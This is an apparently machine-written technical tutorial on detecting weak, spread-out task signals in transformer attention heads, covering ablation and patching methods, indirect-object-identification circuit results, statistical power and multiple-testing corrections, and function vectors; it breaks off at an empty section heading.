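# Finding weak task signals spread across a few attention heads in transformers

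## What a weak, spread-out signal in attention heads is

A transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token's position to another's. A small model has over a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands.

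Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which computations a trained network carries out, and they often begin by looking for the attention heads that produce a particular behaviour. The simplest method is to disable one head at a time and measure how much the output changes. This works well when one head produces most of the behaviour, but it can fail badly when several heads contribute and disabling any one of them changes the output only slightly.

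### How a head computes its output

At every token position a transformer keeps a vector that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each later component reads from it and adds something to it. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices, and three of them turn $x_i$ into shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ by a dot product, for position $i$ itself and every earlier one. It then turns the results into attention weights:

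$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key, and softmax converts a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights and passes the result through its fourth matrix, the output projection:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

So the queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and the values and output projection determine what it writes. All the heads in a layer run in parallel, and the model adds their outputs to the stream. It also adds the outputs of the MLP layers, which work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at the final position and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

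Because the final stream is a sum, each head contributes directly to each logit, and these contributions add, up to the rescaling by the normalisation step. But later heads and MLP layers also take each head's output as input and respond to it nonlinearly, so this indirect part of the head's effect can depend on the outputs of other heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that this dependence disappears when everything downstream is affine (a linear map plus a constant), which is generally not the case in real transformers.

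### A running example and the basic interventions

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the most studied example of a task shared among heads. It tested GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

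Wang and colleagues traced most of this to 26 of the 144 heads. Duplicate Token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Previous Token and Induction heads detect the repetition in a different way. S-Inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Mover heads away from "John", and the Name Movers copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit also has Backup Name Movers and Negative Name Movers, which cause many of the problems described below. Heads are named by layer and number, counted from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9.

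To test a head, a researcher needs a clean prompt, which contains the task information, and a corrupted prompt, a close match that lacks it. For IOI, the usual corruption puts three unrelated names in the sentence, so that no name repeats and there is no single right answer. The choice of corruption can greatly change how important a head appears. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that with three-name corruption, Induction head L5H5 had the second-largest ablation effect of all 144 heads. When they swapped the two names instead, all four Induction heads dropped out of the top 26.

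Ablation replaces a head's output with something uninformative. Wang and colleagues used the head's mean output over three-name sentences. The mean preserves the information that the head is writing some name but removes which name, because that varies between sentences. They found that using zero instead gave noisy results. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant.

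Activation patching copies an output from one run of the model into another. Noising puts corrupted outputs into a clean run to see which behaviour is lost, and denoising puts clean outputs into a corrupted run to see which behaviour is restored. Patching can also make the model favour the wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues gave the four S-Inhibition heads the outputs they have on a sentence with the two names' roles reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, which means the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

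### How a set of heads can carry a signal

Let $E(K)$ be the drop in logit difference from ablating the set of heads $K$. For two heads, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave over:

$$I(a,b) = E(\{a,b\}) - E(\{a\}) - E(\{b\})$$

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to larger sets. The joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on. A set of eight heads has 247 interaction terms, and single ablations measure none of them.

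In idealised form, the main cases look like this:

| How the set carries the signal | Ablating one head | Ablating the whole set | Restoring one head in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant head | Large drop for that head, little for the rest | About that head's own drop | Large recovery for that head |
| Small effects that add up | Small drop | About the sum of the single drops | Small recovery |
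| Heads that work only together | The whole effect disappears | No more than for one head | Nothing |
| Heads that stand in for one another | Little or nothing | Far more than the sum | Nearly full recovery |
| Heads that oppose one another | A drop for some, a rise for others | Close to nothing | A rise for some, a drop for others |

The middle three rows correspond to the ADDER, AND and OR gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They sorted connections in GPT-2 small into these types by comparing what noising and denoising each recovered, then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did very little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The one-removal results partly follow from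 the sorting, which already used noising, but the comparison with two removals does test the classification.

Even when one head seems to dominate, its rank can depend on how its effect is measured. Restoring L9H9, a Name Mover, in a corrupted IOI run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Noising L9H9 in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth, according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

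**Small effects that add up.** *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives an example outside IOI in its study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating the top ten heads together had 0.963 times the sum of their individual effects for one kind of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two other kinds. The paper attributes the higher ratios to dependence between heads. That may be right, but the paper uses KL divergence to measure how far ablation shifts the model's output distribution. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change in logits. Two heads that push the logits the same way can therefore have a joint effect larger than the sum of their individual effects without interacting, a problem that logit difference doesn't have.

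**Heads that work only together.** The S-Inhibition heads can pass on only what earlier heads have detected. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head. In every pair, removing both heads had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Once one head in a chain is gone, removing another has less effect. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a different calculation. Among the ten IOI heads it examined, Induction and S-Inhibition heads cooperate the most, and Duplicate Token and Induction heads are the most interchangeable.

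*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, computes the same joint-minus-sum quantity between attention heads and MLP components and labels a shortfall "redundancy". In the idealised cases, however, a shortfall points to serial dependence, while heads that truly replace each other produce an excess. It is therefore safer to report the number and the sign convention than the label.

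When two components are redundant, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant until someone removes the pair (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). In IOI, this redundancy extends beyond pairs. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once and lost only 5% of the logit difference. Gong and colleagues, whose set-up had a lower baseline, lost 0.28 out of 2.57. The eight documented backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

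Not all eight heads behave like backups, though. Four of them closely resemble Name Movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were present. These three look more like small, steady contributors than backups.

**Some heads work against others.** Noising the Negative Name Mover L10H7 raises the IOI logit difference by 1.25, and noising the other one, L11H10, raises it by 0.83. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains that when earlier layers already predict a token that appears in the text, L10H7 lowers that token's score, which curbs overconfident copying. Removing the Name Movers therefore also leaves L10H7 with less to suppress, and part of the apparent repair comes from this reduced suppression. The paper attributes 39% of self-repair in a narrow task to this mechanism.

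If opposing heads cancel completely, ablating them together has no effect, even though ablating each one alone does. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports a layer with one head that installs a value and another that opposes it, although the evidence is one run on a single pairing. A search could miss such heads if it screens whole layers first and examines heads only in the layers that pass, as *HydraHead* (2026) does to save computation.

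Real sets of heads mix these cases. Noising the 26 IOI heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace the smaller drop to the 118 heads outside the circuit, which raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is working and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is noised.

### Three meanings of "weak"

Researchers call a head's signal weak for three reasons that need different remedies.

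The first is a small effect on the output. Once the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers have been removed from the IOI circuit, also removing L9H0 or L11H9 lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's 3.56.

The second is an effect that is hard to tell from noise, which depends on the measurement as well as the head. The smallest of the 36 pair interactions above was only −0.004, but it is well established because its 95% confidence interval, from 1,000 prompt pairs, excluded zero. When Gong and colleagues held a random set of eight heads at their normal outputs after removing the Name Movers, the loss was 0.27, with a spread of 0.37 across four batches of prompts. That loss is far larger than 0.004, but the true effect could easily be zero. More prompts help here, and the number needed depends on statistical power.

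The third is an effect that appears only when other heads are in a certain state. Noising L10H2 lowers task performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the Name Movers are knocked out. L11H2 hurts performance by 0.36 in the intact model but helps by 0.24 after the same knockout. Using more prompts does not reveal this kind of effect. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can get identical values on every score that uses only single-head measurements on the intact model. Telling them apart requires changing the state of other heads first, which requires some idea of which heads to change.

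### The task

The task is to identify the smallest set of heads that carries a given behaviour and to show that it does. Trying every set is infeasible because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 triples, and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets in all.

Three criteria from Wang and colleagues can define what it means for a set of heads to "carry" a signal. Here $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the proposed set, and $F(S)$ is the average logit difference with everything outside $S$ ablated. Faithfulness means that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the set does the task about as well as the model. Completeness means that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$, so the set and the model still perform similarly after losing the same heads. Minimality means that removing any head in the set changes performance, at least once certain others have been removed.

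Their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets $K$ with a completeness gap as high as 3.09. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads was about as faithful, so measuring faithfulness alone cannot show that such heads are missing. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one connection from each OR gate, and any one will do, so repeated searches can return different circuits that all look correct.

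*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) puts four tests of an attention head in ascending order: whether ablating the head harms the behaviour, whether a simple classifier can read the relevant information from it, whether restoring it repairs the damage, and whether moving its output into a different prompt transfers the operation. A head can pass any of the first three tests and fail the next.

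## Measuring effects that are close to the noise

Each of these tests compares the model's output in two runs. For a weak head, the average difference may be a few hundredths of a logit, while the difference on individual prompts varies by ten times that amount. A set-up error that would barely matter for a dominant head can create or erase the whole result, so researchers should fix the set-up before they look at any head's score.

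### Choices to make before the search

Because a head's score depends on the corruption, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends testing a range of corrupted prompts. The wording of the prompts also matters, apart from any interactions between heads that a new corruption introduces. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely between them.

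Averaging over templates can dilute a weak signal. A head that changes the logit difference by 0.2 on one of four templates, and doesn't change it on the other three, has an average effect of only 0.05. It is safer to score each template separately and pool the ones that agree.

The metric needs to register small changes in the logits. Accuracy changes only when a different token becomes the top prediction, and probability changes little when it is near 0 or 1. Raising the correct answer's logit by 0.05 adds about 0.0125 to a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0005 to a probability of 0.99. Most patching effects are additive in the logits, so *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including at least one continuous metric that is roughly linear in them, such as the logit difference.

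The choice of metric can change where an effect appears to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL to locate factual recall. Its ratio measuring the importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. *Gathered, Not Admitted* had a similar problem with percentile rank, which differs by only 0.0001 between the tokens ranked first and twenty-fifth in the vocabulary. When measured by logarithmic rank, patching the residual stream at layer 39 had at least 17 times the effect of patching anything below the middle layers. With percentile rank, the ratio was between 1.1 and 2.7, and its confidence intervals all included 1.

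The right place to intervene is each head's output before the output projection. Most code stores the weighted averages $z_h = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ of all $H$ heads side by side, then multiplies them by one large matrix:

$$\text{attention output} = W_O\,[z_1; z_2; \ldots; z_H]$$

Replacing $z_h$ changes one head, but after the multiplication, every number in the output can contain a contribution from every head in the layer. In many recent models, several heads also share one set of keys and values, so intervening on a key or value can alter more than one head. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches at $z_h$ for this reason too.

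The replacement value can matter as much as the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task that asks for a year later than the one in the prompt. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. A circuit found with mean replacement had an overlap of 0.571 with one found by patching in corrupted activations, but only 0.298 with one that used a separate mean for each position. These results came from gradient approximations, which are noisier than actual patching, but a weak head that appears under only one replacement value still deserves suspicion.

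Finally, the heads should be tested on different prompts from the ones used to select them. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads with no effect, and each score has a standard error of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.16 by chance, three times the size of a real effect of 0.05. On new prompts, that head's score will fall back towards zero.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* chose its layer and head using a selection group of 25 task instances, then checked its results on 55 new ones. With the layer-39 stream patched, the model gave the answer predicted by the donor prompt more often than chance answers, by 0.400 on the selection group and 0.364 on the new instances. One secondary result was no longer significant on the new instances. The head's ranking was not checked this way because the head screen had used the whole selection group.

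### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined existing code meant to zero one head at a time and found that it instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output, after the projection had mixed the heads together. The code ran without errors and changed the model's logits, so its behaviour gave no sign of the mistake.

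Huang measured the damage with a copying task in GPT-2 small. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang split 200 examples equally into a discovery set and a held-out set. A head's score was how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, in nats (units of natural logarithm), when Huang set the head's output to zero.

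Across the 144 heads, scores from the faulty and corrected interventions had a correlation of 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again shared no heads. Huang's corrected code tests whether the intervention zeroes only the requested head's slice and whether removing the intervention restores the original output. These tests take little compute and would have caught the error.

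The audit also compared accuracy with log-probability. GPT-2 small got 0.0% on a set of addition problems, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there, but its log-probability could still change. On copying, the model scored 99.5% even though its average log-probability was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of only about 0.44. An ablation could therefore reduce its confidence considerably before its accuracy changed.

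With the corrected intervention, the ranking was very stable. The rank correlation between the discovery and held-out sets was 0.974 over all 144 heads. The five highest-scoring heads from the discovery set had an average held-out effect of 0.412 nats (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474).

Huang compared this with 1,000 random draws of five heads, whose effects averaged 0.029, and 1,000 draws from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.051. No draw of either kind matched the selected heads, which gives p = 0.001, the smallest value 1,000 draws can produce. But these figures are averages of single-head effects. Huang did not ablate the five heads together, so the audit can't show whether they work as a set.

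It is also unclear whether the heads matter for copying in particular. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying, which left 0.139 nats for the five selected heads and 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, having committed to report the result whatever it was, and the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass this test, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

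For GPT-2 small, the most likely explanation is that at least some of these heads support text processing in general. Four of the five are in the first two layers, and none is L5H5, the Induction head from the IOI circuit. Zeroing a head also puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, and Huang did not check the results with mean ablation. A stable ranking shows that the measurement is repeatable, but it may still reflect general disruption.

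### How many prompts a weak effect needs

A power calculation gives the number of prompts needed to detect an effect of a given size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives one for comparing two language models on the same questions, and the same formula works for comparing one model with and without a head. When the runs are deterministic, it reduces to:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

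Here $\delta$ is the true average effect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the effect across prompt pairs. The false-positive rate is $\alpha$, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The two $z$ values are the matching cut-offs on a standard normal curve.

If the true effect is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.5, testing one head named in advance with 80% power and $\alpha = 0.05$ takes $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 100$, or about 785 pairs. Testing more heads creates more chances for a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

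| Search | Threshold for each head | Prompt pairs | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named head | 0.05 | 785 | 785 |
| Ten named candidates | 0.005 | 1,330 | 13,300 |
| Sweep of 1,000 heads | 0.00005 | 2,400 | 2.4 million |

The full sweep needs only about three times as many prompts as the single test, because the cut-off grows slowly as the threshold falls. But it has to run every prompt for every head, so it takes about 180 times as much computation as testing ten candidates. The number of prompts depends more on the size of the effect. Halving the effect to 0.025 quadruples every pair count in the table.

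These figures assume a paired comparison, in which each prompt is run both with and without the head. If the logit difference has standard deviation $s$ in both conditions, and its values in the two conditions have correlation $\rho$, then $\sigma^2 = 2s^2(1-\rho)$. With $s = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.95$, $\sigma$ is 0.47. Using different prompts for the two conditions would raise $\sigma$ to 2.12 and require 20 times as many prompts.

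The value of $\sigma$ should come from a pilot run, because it varies widely. When Méloux and colleagues patched individual connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean effect. If that ratio held for a weak head, a few prompts would be enough, whereas the example above assumes a standard deviation ten times the mean. The IOI interaction of −0.004 was clear from 1,000 prompt pairs, which also implies a low standard deviation, no more than about 0.065. Méloux and colleagues found gradient approximations much noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

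Prompts that share a template, a set of names or a donor are not fully independent, and treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a standard error formula that accounts for such clusters. If prompts come in groups of ten and effects within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of prompts rises by a factor of 1.9, from 785 to about 1,490.

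The list of selected heads can be unstable even when the average is precise, because small changes in score move components across the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly redrew prompts from the same dataset and reran their circuit search, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.561. They suggest at least 100 such resamples, and tentatively propose an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Wu and colleagues found that a more careful gradient score gave equal or higher overlaps than the standard one, so part of the instability comes from the gradient approximation.

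### Testing many heads without losing the weak ones

Bonferroni is a demanding standard when the aim is to find many weak heads. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. The usual procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which:

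$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The first $k$ heads then count as discoveries. With $q = 0.05$, at most 5% of them should be false on average, if the tests are independent or have a suitable kind of positive dependence.

The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold loosens as more heads show an effect. In a sweep of 1,000 heads, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.00005 or less from every head. If 50 heads pass the Benjamini–Hochberg test, the fiftieth, ranked from the smallest p-value to the largest, needs only 0.0025. A head with the effect size in the table would need about 1,490 prompt pairs to meet that threshold with 80% power, compared with 2,400 under Bonferroni. If only one head has an effect, the two methods are almost equally strict, so Benjamini–Hochberg helps most when the signal is spread out.

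Its guarantee covers the complete list of discoveries, but not a few heads picked from that list because they fit a story. A p-value computed from $B$ random draws also cannot be lower than $1/(B+1)$, so reaching 0.00005 requires at least 19,999 draws, however large the effect.

### The draw of donor prompts

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix a result that depends on an arbitrary choice, such as which donor prompt supplies activations to which target in activation patching. *Gathered, Not Admitted* tested the effect of this choice in Qwen3.6-27B, on a task that required the model to track objects as they swapped places. It patched 42 components, including the residual stream, whole attention and MLP blocks, and individual heads, and measured how far an internal readout moved towards the donor's value.

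The study repeated the experiment with four random pairings of donors and targets. At a false discovery rate of 0.05, the pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, but only 14 components were significant in all four. Other metrics gave different totals but the same pattern, with 13 components significant in all four pairings on one metric and 18 on another.

Twelve components passed in some pairings and failed in others. Ten of them were individual heads with effects between 0.001 and 0.005 in size, the kind that a search for weak heads is meant to find. The residual stream and whole attention blocks were stable across pairings.

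Some of these heads probably have real effects that the experiment was too small to detect reliably. For example, head 17 of layer 39 had four positive effects (0.0028, 0.0020, 0.0012 and 0.0036) but passed the correction only twice. If a head has a 70% chance of passing in each of four independent runs, it has only a 24% chance of passing in all of them. Requiring a head to pass in every pairing guards well against false positives, but it also excludes some heads with weak but real effects.

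When the heads are weak, it would be better to use the extra runs to give each target several donors and average their effects before testing. The 14 survivors are best treated as a conservative core.

### Measuring several heads together

A group of weak heads can be easier to detect than any one of its members. Suppose $k$ heads each have effect $\delta$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ across prompts. If their effects add and vary independently, ablating the whole group gives an effect of $k\delta$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{k}\,\sigma$. The signal-to-noise ratio then changes as follows:

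$$\frac{k\delta}{\sqrt{k}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{k}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

For nine heads, the ratio triples, so the number of prompt pairs needed falls by a factor of nine, from 785 to about 87 in the earlier example.

This gain depends on several assumptions that real heads may not meet. If the heads tend to have large effects on the same prompts, their noise adds up along with their signal. With a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair of heads, the gain is $\sqrt{k/(1+(k-1)\rho)}$. For nine heads, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the gain from 3 to 1.34, and a correlation of 1 removes it.

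Interactions between heads can increase or decrease the gain. It is larger for heads that compensate for one another, smaller for heads that work in series, and can vanish if some heads counteract the rest.

The group must also consist mostly of relevant heads. If only $m$ of the nine have the effect and the rest add noise of the same size, the gain is $m/3$. A group with three relevant heads is therefore no easier to detect than one of those heads alone, and a group with only one is three times harder. Joint testing works best when there is already a reason to group particular heads, and that reason must not come from their scores on the test prompts. A positive result also doesn't show which heads in the group are responsible.

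### How widely a signal is spread

Researchers also need a way to describe whether a signal is concentrated in a few heads or distributed over many. One measure is the effective number of heads. If $s_h$ is the effect of head $h$, it is:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_h |s_h|\right)^2}{\sum_h s_h^2}$$

Ten heads with equal effects give 10. One head with an effect of 1.0 and nine with effects of 0.1 give $1.9^2/1.09$, or about 3.3. Multiplying all the effects by the same constant does not change the value, so it can be compared across tasks with different scales.

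Noise inflates the effective number, though, because taking absolute values turns random errors around zero into positive contributions. Suppose a model has 144 heads, of which one has an effect of 1.0 and the others have none. With the earlier standard deviation of 0.5, measuring each head on 100 prompt pairs would give an effective number of about 33. With 2,400 pairs it would be about 4.6, still well above the true value of 1. The measure therefore needs to be compared with what noise alone would produce.

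*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to study heads involved in a simple form of introspection. The researchers fine-tuned language models, mainly Llama-3.2-1B, to report the activation of one of their own neurons. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models reported natural activations accurately, but when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, the reports often didn't match the new one. The models had learned to predict the value from other information in the text. Training on both natural and replaced values largely fixed this.

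In the retrained models, Tang and colleagues mean-ablated each head in the layers after the neuron. They scored each head by how much its ablation reduced the correlation between the reported and actual values, once for natural activations and once for replaced ones. They then calculated the effective number in two ways, first using only the heads whose ablation made the reports worse, and then using the absolute effects of all heads, including those whose ablation made the reports better.

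Reports of replaced values depend on fewer heads than reports of natural values if only helpful heads are counted, but they involve more heads if absolute effects are counted. Based on the first count, Tang and colleagues describe the replaced signal as sparse and the natural one as dense. They suggest that the additional heads in the second count read conflicting information from the surrounding text and restrain the helpful heads.

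That may be true, but extra noise in the scores for replaced values could also raise the absolute count. Tang and colleagues describe the measure as roughly the number of heads that contribute above noise, but its formula has no term for noise. The contrast between sparse and dense signals therefore holds only for the heads that help.

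## Scoring heads one at a time with mediation analysis

The simplest search tests each head separately and ranks the results. Its theory comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. Suppose a drug acts on a patient directly and also leads the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. The part of the drug's effect that comes through the aspirin, the mediator here, is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

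Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to language models. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The treatment was to replace "nurse" with "man", and the mediators included individual attention heads. If $y$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, then a head's indirect effect, in the form that the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives, is:

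$$\frac{y(\text{nurse prompt, with the head's output from the man prompt})}{y(\text{nurse prompt})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the head has no effect. Another survey, *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), summarises the main findings: the bias effects came from a small part of the network, and some components strengthened or suppressed the effects of others.

### The procedure

Later studies follow much the same steps, often with a logit difference as the outcome:

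1. Choose a metric and a set of paired clean and corrupted prompts.
2. Run the model on both prompts in a pair and store every head's output.
3. Pick one head and run the model again with that head noised or denoised.
4. Subtract to find how much the metric changed, and average the change over all pairs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every head, rank the heads and keep those at the top.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a single patching experiment as three forward passes (clean, corrupted and patched). The first two can be reused for every head, so scoring $H$ heads in one direction takes $H + 2$ passes per prompt pair. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so scoring them all on 1,000 prompt pairs takes about a million passes.

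Because of step 5, this method detects dominant effects. A weak head makes the list only if its score exceeds the highest scores that irrelevant heads get from noise.

### Function vectors

In the influential paper *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) applied mediation analysis to in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. They studied more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. To corrupt the prompts, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer showed the task.

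They first averaged each head's output at the last token over the clean prompts $P_t$ for a task $t$:

$$\bar a_h^t = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

They then inserted this average into a run on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose. This is the causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_h(\tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_h := \bar a_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

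The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of this quantity over all shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$ and all tasks $T$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}_h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\mathrm{CIE}_h(\tilde p)$$

AIE is a denoising score. Inserting an average output instead of the output from one prompt removes the details of particular examples and keeps what the prompts for a task have in common.

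For each task, Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads to make a "function vector". They then added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives accuracy over six tasks, counting only questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Heads used | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
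|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Adding GPT-J's average residual stream instead gave only 79.5% and 9.5%. A small group of heads therefore carries the task in a more usable form than the whole stream does.

The method still favours dominant heads. Because AIE averages over tasks, a head that raises the correct probability by 0.2 in one task out of 40 scores only 0.005. Todd and colleagues also chose the number of heads roughly in proportion to model size, not by finding a gap in the scores, so the eleventh head in GPT-J may still matter. With no examples, the vector leaves GPT-J 42.5 points short of full accuracy. Missing heads may explain some of that shortfall, but so may the method of adding one fixed vector at one layer, which only crudely replaces what the heads normally do.

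### Where a few heads dominate

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) also used single-head scores successfully, in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The model saw two example images with a nonsense label and chose which of two other images deserved the same label. One had new objects in the same pattern, such as small, large, small. The other reused the objects from the examples but broke the pattern. Gemma-4-26B, a Google model, chose the image that kept the pattern 99.7% of the time.

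The pattern match was image A in the clean prompt and image B in the corrupted prompt. Minegishi and colleagues noised each head at the last token and measured the change in the margin between the letters A and B. Most heads had almost no effect. Noising the strongest, L28H12, lowered the log-odds of the pattern answer by 1.02. In the larger Gemma-4-31B, the strongest head had an effect of 11.7, four to five times that of the next strongest. In five further models, the strongest head's effect was between 0.32 and 1.36.

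They then zeroed heads in Gemma-4-26B and collected 60 judgements in each condition:

| Heads zeroed | Answering directly | Reasoning in words first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| L28H12 | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50% | 100% |

So the ranking found heads that matter, although even here the top head accounts for only part of the drop. The ablated model recovers completely when it writes out its reasoning, which Minegishi and colleagues take as evidence for a separate route through language. These three heads are therefore necessary only when the model answers directly, and a head's score applies to just one way of doing the task.

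It is less clear what the heads carry. The correct letter differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so a head that only writes "A" or "B" after other components have compared the images would score as highly as a head that compares them. The ablation had no random-head control, and every trial appeared in both orders, so a damaged model that always chose the same letter would score exactly 50%.

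In a second test, zeroing the same three heads reduced accuracy more than zeroing three random heads. The test used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles whose answers are grids of colours, so the result counts against the idea that these heads only pick a letter. The paper is inconsistent about where the patch goes. The main text puts it after the output projection, but the appendix describes the same code acting on the projection's input, which is the right place for changing one head.

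*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) tested on a larger scale whether heads with high individual scores also matter together. The task was to complete abstract sequences such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The researchers ranked the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B by average indirect effect and zeroed them from the top down. Removing 125 heads, or 2.4%, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Across 17 models, removing the top 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. The random heads were not matched to the selected heads by layer, so differences between layers may explain part of the gap.

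### Estimating the scores with gradients

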